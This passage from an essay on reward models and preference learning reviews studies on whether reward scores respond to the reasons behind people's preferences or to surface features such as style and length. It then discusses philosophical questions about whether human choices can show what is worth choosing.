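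As with corrections for bias, the developer has to decide beforehand which changes shouldn't affect the score. A reward model that gave every response the same score would pass any test of this kind, so the developer also needs some changes that should affect the score.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, test explanations of scores in both directions. If the explanation is that a reward model favours concrete examples, adding some to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing them from the higher-scoring one should lower it. For three reward models, GPT-4o's explanations correctly predicted the preferred response 75–79% of the time, but only 35–38% of the features it named passed both tests. Training a separate model on the test results raised this share to 38–48%. Some features may have failed because the rewriting changed other things too, but a plausible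 explanation of a high score is still weak evidence of what raised it.

Researchers have also given reward models crossed tests much like the rice question. The hard cases in the 2025 benchmark RM-Bench pair a correct but plainer response with a wrong one in a more attractive style. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models do little better than chance on these cases. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a reward model that follows a principle written in words. This model did notably worse on the hard cases when the principle gave length and accuracy equal importance than when it put accuracy first. The model could evidently identify the accurate response, but the person who wrote the principle had to supply the judgment that accuracy matters more.

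A reward model's score partly tracks things other than what people like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favour vague and jargon-heavy answers more than people do. The language model a reward model is built from also affects its scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer fitted to the same comparisons. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

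Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data and found the same difference. It shrank as they added comparisons. About 100,000 removed most of the gap between Gemma and Llama, but did not close the gap between either model and a third, Qwen. Any developer can run this check by fitting two reward models with different starting points to the same data. Where the two disagree, the comparisons don't determine the score, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to what the annotators liked or to their reasons.

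### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models learn people's values from their choices or only the surface features that go with those values. It defines deep values as things people want to want on reflection, such as justice, and shallow preferences as things people simply want, such as a formal style of address. Six of the eleven deep values are duties from W. D. Ross's moral philosophy, and the other five come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Crowd workers rated possible shallow preferences, and the researchers kept 20.

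In each test, a model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices that one user has made between AI agents. The user might always choose an agent that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that is fair and speaks informally, so the value and the style predict these choices equally well. The test question then offers a choice between an agent that avoids harm but speaks informally and a fair one that speaks formally. A model that relies on the value will predict that the user chooses the informal agent.

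Ashkinaze and colleagues wrote 12,000 test questions, set in areas such as healthcare and finance, and gave them to nine models, including versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3. On average, the models chose according to the user's value 30% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%. Even the best model did so only 40% of the time. Showing the models more of the user's choices made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The rate depended more on which value the user held, and was 51% when the user favoured tradition.

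Explicitly telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the average to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because they often focused on the surface features when reasoning.

Without the instruction, a low result isn't clearly a mistake. The examples fit a user who cares about formality just as well as one who cares about harm, so the result shows only which explanation a model favours when both fit. The instruction removes that ambiguity, which makes 33% the more troubling figure. The models did well on a related task that named the values for them, so they seem to have had trouble working out which value was at stake. This may also be why an instruction helped so much more in *RewardAnything*, where it named accuracy outright. It is hard to say how bad 33% is, though, because nobody measured how people do on the test itself. Ashkinaze and colleagues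 did have people check the materials, and they could recognize the values in the options.

The benchmark also provides little direct evidence about reward models. It tests whether a language model can predict one user's choice from examples in a prompt, whereas a reward model typically learns from many thousands of comparisons by many people. In those comparisons, values and surface features are rarely perfectly correlated, which is why Ashkinaze and colleagues call their design a "worst-case" scenario. Newer models have long since replaced the nine they tested, and nobody seems to have published results for the successors, so the figures may not describe current systems.

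### New conflicts between values

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, come closer to testing preference training itself. For each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, they found 4,000 existing comparisons in which one response was clearly closer to the value. They used direct preference optimization to train copies of four language models on one value at a time. They then tested the trained models on 11,188 dilemmas in which two values supported different actions.

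The researchers measured how much training on one value changed a model's support for each of the others. If a model acted on fairness in 60% of the relevant dilemmas before it was trained on honesty and in 80% afterwards, the training closed half of the remaining gap:

(0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

They then tried to predict these effects in advance. The similarity between two values' written descriptions had almost no predictive power, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity between the network's internal activity when it applied each value was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. A method of this kind could reach at most about 0.89.

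If comparisons taught a model the reasons behind a value, values with related meanings should rise and fall together. Similarity between descriptions of the values predicted this poorly, perhaps partly because the measure of similarity was crude, but the same measure did much better with examples of behaviour. So the name of a value seems to be a poor guide to what a model learns from comparisons that favour it. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, a lesson that a person who understood why empathy is good would not draw.

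Consistent priorities are not a sure sign of sensitivity to reasons either. The blog post *brief explorations in llm value rankings* ranks each language model's values by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to its choices, then uses the ranking to predict further choices. The predictions were right 62% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and 88% for xAI's Grok-4. A high figure suggests that a model applies much the same priorities in every case. But respect for copyright should count for more when a user asks for a whole novel than when they ask for its first line. A less predictable model might be responding to differences like this, or it might be erratic.

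### Experts, stated reasons and internal features

Agreement with experts is good evidence that a score picks out better responses on the experts' own subject, but weaker evidence of how it does so. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a search for surface cues in RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models. In the test's safety questions, the presence of an apologetic refusal almost always predicted the label. A reward model could therefore agree with those labels by responding to apologies.

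Cases in which experts and annotators disagree are more informative. Suppose ten food scientists choose the short answer about the rice and cite the toxin, while most annotators choose the long one. If the reward model scores the short answer higher, it isn't just predicting annotators' choices. This could happen because the language model it was built from was probably trained on text about food poisoning, and inherited knowledge can also make a reward model's scores better than its annotators' judgments.

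OpenAI has tested stated reasons with members of the public. Its CoVal dataset, released in January 2026, combines people's rankings of responses to contested prompts with explicit criteria for judging them. Scores built from the criteria predicted rankings that OpenAI had held back, which suggests that the criteria are related to what people choose. It doesn't show that the criteria are good, because both the criteria and the rankings came from members of the public.

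Other merits may be hard to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, including votes on short stories, decisions on academic papers and prizes for mathematical proofs. They compared two models, one that could use only checkable measures and written criteria, and another that also learned directly from the texts. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, they estimate that at least 85% of the shared preference can be put into words. In fields such as creative writing and peer review, the figure falls as low as 61%.

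A reasons-based reading can accept this, since a story's rhythm can be a reason to prefer it even if nobody can describe the rhythm. But accepting it makes the reading harder to check. Spangher and colleagues tried to remove irrelevant influences, such as the time of day someone posted a text, but they don't claim to have shown that the remainder is tacit knowledge. Some of it could be a bias that nobody has described.

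A model's own explanations are not conclusive evidence, because the reasons it gives can depend on how its developer justified the rules it was trained on. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares models trained on rules that favoured, among other things, American products. One model was trained to see the rules as justified by their benefits to America, and it cited those benefits when explaining why it chose American options. Another was trained to see the rules as assigned to it, and it cited the rules.

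Researchers can also inspect a reward model's internal features, which avoids relying on what anyone says. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into many separate features, and found that reward models rely too heavily on unstable features, in a pattern distinct enough to detect and correct without retraining. A researcher might similarly find a feature that responds to false statements and test whether suppressing it closes the score gap between the wrong answer about the rice and the correct one. If it does, the wrong answer was scoring lower because it was false. Failing to find such a feature would show much less, because the network could spread the same information over many features.

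### Information and reflection

Two tests are more revealing than checking annotators for consistency: whether their choices change when they learn something or think harder, and whether the reward score predicts the earlier choices or the later ones. Consistency checks can show that a preference is stable, but an annotator who doesn't know that a substance is toxic can choose the same uninformed answer every time.

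In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a study of this kind with five computer science graduate students. Each student chose a difficult request to an AI assistant, ranked four answers to it, and described the ideal answer and the considerations behind that ideal. They then spent about 35 minutes with a tool that shows possible answers as a tree, where each branch is a decision about how to read the request or what to assume.

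Two of the five students changed their ideal answer. One, whose question was about why skin-whitening products are popular in some Asian countries, at first wanted the assistant to lead with the harm these products do. After using the tool, this student wanted it to explain the history and the market and ask what the user would like to explore. A third student still wanted the assistant to refuse to polish an essay that called colonization a blessing for indigenous people, but only after considering an exception for class exercises and deciding that people would exploit it. Comparing this student's answers before and after would show no change, even though the student now had a better reason for the choice.

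Confidence rose for three students and fell for two, one of whom explained that "the fact that I've gotten more clarity makes me less confident". This is a reason not to treat confidence as a sign of good judgment. Otherwise, the study is too small to show much. It had no comparison group, so the students might have changed their answers after any further half hour of thought, and an AI system wrote the decisions they considered. But it does show that a first ranking can differ from what a thoughtful person wants soon afterwards.

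People who compare advice also respond both to what it recommends and to why. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tried to separate the two with 121 people in the US and UK. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read replies from three AI advisors to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a work presentation. For someone who put kindness above achievement, the replies were roughly these:

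| What matched the participant | Recommendation | Reason | Share who would ask this advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home | You can sustain the friendship better if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

The most popular advisor shared people's reasons but rejected their decision. However, the first two rows show that matching reasons made no detectable difference when the recommendation was the same, which counts against concluding that people care more about reasons than about conclusions. Participants may have liked hearing a case for the other option in terms they already accepted. Some may also have already favoured the other option, because Park and colleagues inferred each person's decision from the questionnaire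 rather than asking for it. The study can't rule this out because no advisor disagreed with participants on both reasons and decision.

The preference also depended on the advisor's job. When participants imagined using the same advisors for new tasks, the one that matched only their reasons lost its lead. The share who wanted no advisor rose from 12% for a consultation to 38% for an advisor that would act on their behalf. A choice between two pieces of advice can therefore reflect the conclusion, the argument, the novelty of either, or what the person plans to do with them. Even a clear preference for matching reasons would not show that the reasons were good, because someone who put achievement above kindness would have received the opposite reasons and perhaps preferred them.

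### Can choices show what is worth choosing?

Someone could accept every test so far and still object that none of them is evidence about value. The philosopher David Hume observed that factual premises alone never entail what ought to be. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) applies this to preference data. When a person picks one response over another, the record is the same whether the choice came from a deep moral commitment, a whim, a wish to conform, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to influence how the AI system behaves later. Spizzirri argues that more records won't help, because what people chose and what they ought to choose are different questions.

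This conflates two problems. The first is distinguishing a commitment from a whim or a misunderstanding, which other evidence can often do, for instance if a researcher explains the toxin or asks again next week. The second is showing that the commitment is a good one. No such evidence can show that, and Hume's point applies only to this second problem. It applies to every theory of value, including the preference-satisfaction account, which needs the premise that satisfying preferences is good. No record of preferences can establish that premise.

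Spizzirri doubts that objective moral facts would help, even if they exist. Philosophers who believe in them disagree about what they are, and a developer would still have to find out whether the data tracked the facts or only a biased sample of human behaviour. Constructivists, who think that a rational procedure determines what is right, disagree about the procedure. But Spizzirri allows that if there are moral facts, alignment becomes a problem of estimating them. Estimating them would require evidence and some starting assumptions, but not proof.

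One source of assumptions is cases on which people agree. Nearly everyone accepts that a true answer about food poisoning is better than an otherwise similar false one. A developer can check how often annotators or a reward model get such cases right, and trust them accordingly on similar cases that nobody has checked. If they do well, and if truth counts in a response's favour, then their ratings are a good guide to that part of its value. But people agree mostly about easy cases, and success on those may not carry over to harder ones.

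Reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls, can go further. People start with their judgments about particular cases and the principles they accept, and when the two conflict, they revise whichever they are less sure of. Preference comparisons could supply some of the judgments. If annotators keep choosing flattering answers but accept that flattery doesn't make an answer better, they have to revise one or the other, and most would probably reject their choices. The student with the colonization essay did something similar by testing a refusal against a possible exception. But people who start with bad judgments may only make them consistent, and those who start with different judgments may never agree.

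Hume thought that the joint verdict of good critics sets the standard of taste. When judges from different backgrounds know the subject, work independently and still agree, the merits of the response may be the best explanation. A researcher first has to rule out other explanations. Ten annotators who learned the job from the same examples are not independent, and neither are two reward models built on the same language model. Someone also has to decide which judges are competent. A track record can show competence in food safety, but nobody keeps one for tact, where it is tempting to call people competent because they agree with us.

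Each of these replies relies on some judgment about value that didn't come from the choices. So they answer the claim that choices can't be evidence of value, but not the claim that choices are never enough by themselves. Accepting the second claim concedes less than it may seem to, because a developer who calls the short answer about the rice better has already made such a judgment.

### What would count against a reasons-based reading

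A reasons-based reading of a reward model could be wrong. If the reheating answer wins whether the rice was in the fridge or on the counter, the score isn't responding to what makes the advice good. The same is true if adding headings to a wrong answer consistently raises its score above a right one's. One failure would not be decisive, because a score might respond to reasons in cooking but not in medicine. The RM-Bench results cast doubt on the reading for many reward models when the more attractive response is the incorrect one, which is also when a developer most needs the reading to be true. The results are weaker evidence about prompts where the better response is also the more attractive one, because a score that responded only to style could still rank those responses correctly.

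The reading could also be wrong about value itself, which is much harder to test. The clearest counterexample would be a response that informed and thoughtful people call better even though nothing about it counts in its favour. The preferences that Spangher and colleagues couldn't put into words don't qualify, because a response can have merits that no one has described. Lasting disagreement would also be some evidence against the reading. If well-informed people kept disagreeing about whether a eulogy should be funny, and each person's view just followed their own taste, it would be easier to believe that the better eulogy is whichever one the family wants.

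A buck-passer can reply that what the family wants is itself a reason to prefer that eulogy. This is sensible for eulogies, but a buck-passer who treats people's wishes as decisive in every case, including that of the user who would rather have compliments even if it means a bad night, will rank all responses exactly as the preference-satisfaction account does. No observation could then distinguish the two accounts.
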